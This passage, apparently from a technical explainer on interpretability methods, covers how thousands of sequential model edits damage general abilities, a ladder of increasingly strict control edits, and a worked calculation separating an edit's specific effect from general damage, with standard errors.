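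### Damage from repeated edits

Small harms can add up when researchers make many edits to the same model. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports experiments on Llama 3 and other models in which several earlier methods reduced scores on general language tasks to nearly zero within about 4,000 edits. Limiting the growth of the inserted vectors kept most scores stable through 20,877 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) describes methods whose scores stayed largely stable through 30,000. The damage therefore depends partly on the editing method, so a collapse after thousands of edits is weak evidence about whether any component's label is correct.

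The damage from an edit is related to both the size and the direction of the weight change. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) found that general abilities declined as the edited weights drifted further from the originals, and that a method with less drift preserved those abilities after 10,000 edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) links collapse after 2,000 edits to changes in a matrix's strongest singular directions. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that even a small change can do great harm in directions where activations normally vary little, because the change is large compared with the usual signal there.

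Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, shows how easily standard tests miss such damage. After making 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5 7B, he gave the model passages that agreed or disagreed with what it remembered about unedited facts, and measured how strongly it preferred one answer to the other. A useful model should be right most often when this preference is strongest. The harm score below is the rise in average error when the model first answers the questions it is most confident about and gradually includes the rest. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25%.

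| Change to the model | MMLU | Perplexity | Rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 9.8 | 0 |
| Random noise of matching size | 62.5% | 9.9 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 cautious LoRA edits | 62.8% | 29.0 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 edits with MEMIT, a version of ROME for many facts | 60.5% | 11.5 | 0.102 |
| Severe random noise | 37.3% | 26.0 | 0.088 |

The LoRA edits left MMLU scores unchanged but made the model much worse at deciding which passages to trust. Perplexity did reveal a problem with LoRA, so using more than one general measure would have helped. MEMIT changed both perplexity and MMLU scores only slightly.

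MMLU scores fell to chance in three of the five model-method combinations that Anand tried, even though the edits succeeded every time and answers about neighbouring facts looked normal. A label test usually needs only one edit at a time, so researchers can avoid accumulated damage by restoring the original weights before each edit.

### Controls in order of strictness

Each control edit in this table keeps the conditions of the ones above it and adds another:

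| Control | Added condition | Rival explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Random component | The same kind of edit | Any edit would have this effect |
| Same layer | The same place in the network | Edits at this depth harm most tasks |
| Same edit size | An equally large change to the layer's output on typical text | The labelled edit was simply larger |
| Same effect on unrelated text | An equal KL divergence there | The edit damaged the model in general |
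| Different label | Equal activity on the test prompts, but another meaning | Any meaningful component active here would do |

The location of the control edits can reverse the result of a comparison. Borobia and colleagues removed the six standard attention layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, which raised its perplexity from 7.6 to 625. Removing random sets of six layers gave an average perplexity of 41,154 across five sets. One of those sets included the model's first layer, which isn't a standard attention layer, and had a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged only about 350. Removing the attention layers therefore looks less harmful than removing random layers when that set is included, and more harmful when it is excluded.

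It also helps to use many controls and report all of their results instead of only an average. If the labelled component has a larger effect than all $n$ controls, the smallest p-value the comparison can give is $1/(n+1)$, which is 0.17 for five controls and 0.01 for 99. Huang's 1,000 random draws of heads were enough for a precise comparison.

Researchers should compare the sizes of edits by how much they change the layer's output rather than its weights, because a large weight change has no effect if the activations have no component along the input direction it acts on. The CLIP background experiment did not control for the size of its random edits.

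Equal size doesn't guarantee equal damage either. In Anand's experiment, random noise the same size as the edit did almost nothing, probably because most random directions have little to do with the model's computations. This made it a weak control. He also increased the noise in five steps, which showed how much harm to expect at each level of general damage. MEMIT caused more harm than noise that reduced MMLU scores far more, which is much better evidence of a specific effect than the comparison with size-matched noise.

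A researcher testing a label can do the same by strengthening the control until its KL divergence on unrelated text matches that of the labelled edit. For small edits, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the strength, so doubling a control's strength should raise a divergence of 0.01 to about 0.04. If matching would require an unnaturally strong control, weakening the labelled edit is better. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) uses a related safeguard, choosing each edit's strength under a limit on how much the edit may harm language modelling.

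The hardest control to pass is a comparison with random features that are active on the test inputs. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) used this control in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, where they looked for sparse autoencoder features that cause wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in two Gemma 3 models. Edits to the selected features changed the gap between the right answer and the strongest wrong answer by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for random active features. The random features therefore had almost four fifths as large an effect as the selected ones. A comparison with inactive features would have made the selection seem far more important than it was.

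For the water direction, a good control would be a direction labelled "trees" that is equally active on descriptions of lakes in forests. The clearest test is to ablate each direction separately and measure the effect on both water words and tree words. Ablating the water direction should lower the probability of "lake" more than that of "oak", and ablating the tree direction should do the opposite, a pattern that general damage to the model can't easily explain.

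When an edit writes something new, the researcher can also edit the same component towards a different target as a control. Anand trained each edit towards the answer from a different fact. After 100 edits with a more aggressive LoRA setting, these shuffled edits reproduced all of the narrowing of the model's preferences that the real edits had caused, so he attributed the narrowing to the training procedure. After 1,000 edits, the shuffled edits destroyed the model, so they were no longer useful as a control.

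### Calculating the specific effect

Suppose an edit to the water direction lowers the log-probability of the right word by 0.50 nats on water prompts and by 0.35 on an equally difficult task about trees. A matched control lowers them by 0.10 and 0.08. The specific effect is the extra loss on water prompts, minus the extra loss that the control also causes there:

$$(0.50 - 0.35) - (0.10 - 0.08) = 0.15 - 0.02 = 0.13 \text{ nats}.$$

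A loss of 0.13 nats is about a quarter of the raw effect of 0.50 nats. It lowers the probability of the right word by about 12%, whereas a loss of 0.50 nats lowers it by about 39%.

The calculation assumes that general damage harms both tasks by the same number of nats, apart from the 0.02 difference in the control. But the control harmed the water task 1.25 times as much as the tree task, and this ratio, rather than the difference, might stay constant as the damage grows. An edit that harms the tree task by 0.35 nats would then harm the water task by $1.25 \times 0.35 \approx 0.44$ nats through general damage alone, leaving a specific effect of only about 0.06 nats.

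To check, the researcher can strengthen the control until it also raises the loss on the tree task by 0.35 nats, then measure its effect on the water task. If the water loss rises by 0.37 nats, the first calculation was right, and if it rises by 0.44, the second was. Repeating this with several controls at several strengths gives a curve that predicts the increase in loss on water prompts from the increase on tree prompts. The specific effect is how far the labelled edit lies above that curve.

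The subtraction also treats the whole 0.35 as damage. If the water direction helps with tree words too, perhaps because lakes and forests often appear together, the 0.13 understates its effect on water words. Testing other tasks of similar difficulty would reveal this, because the loss would be large for tree words but small for words about kitchens or clothing.

If the errors in the four measurements are independent and each measurement has a standard error of 0.03, the standard error of the specific effect is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.03^2} = 0.06$. The estimate of 0.13 is then only about two standard errors from zero, while the raw effect of 0.50 is almost 17 standard errors from zero. Showing that the effect is specific may therefore take many more prompts than detecting the raw effect.
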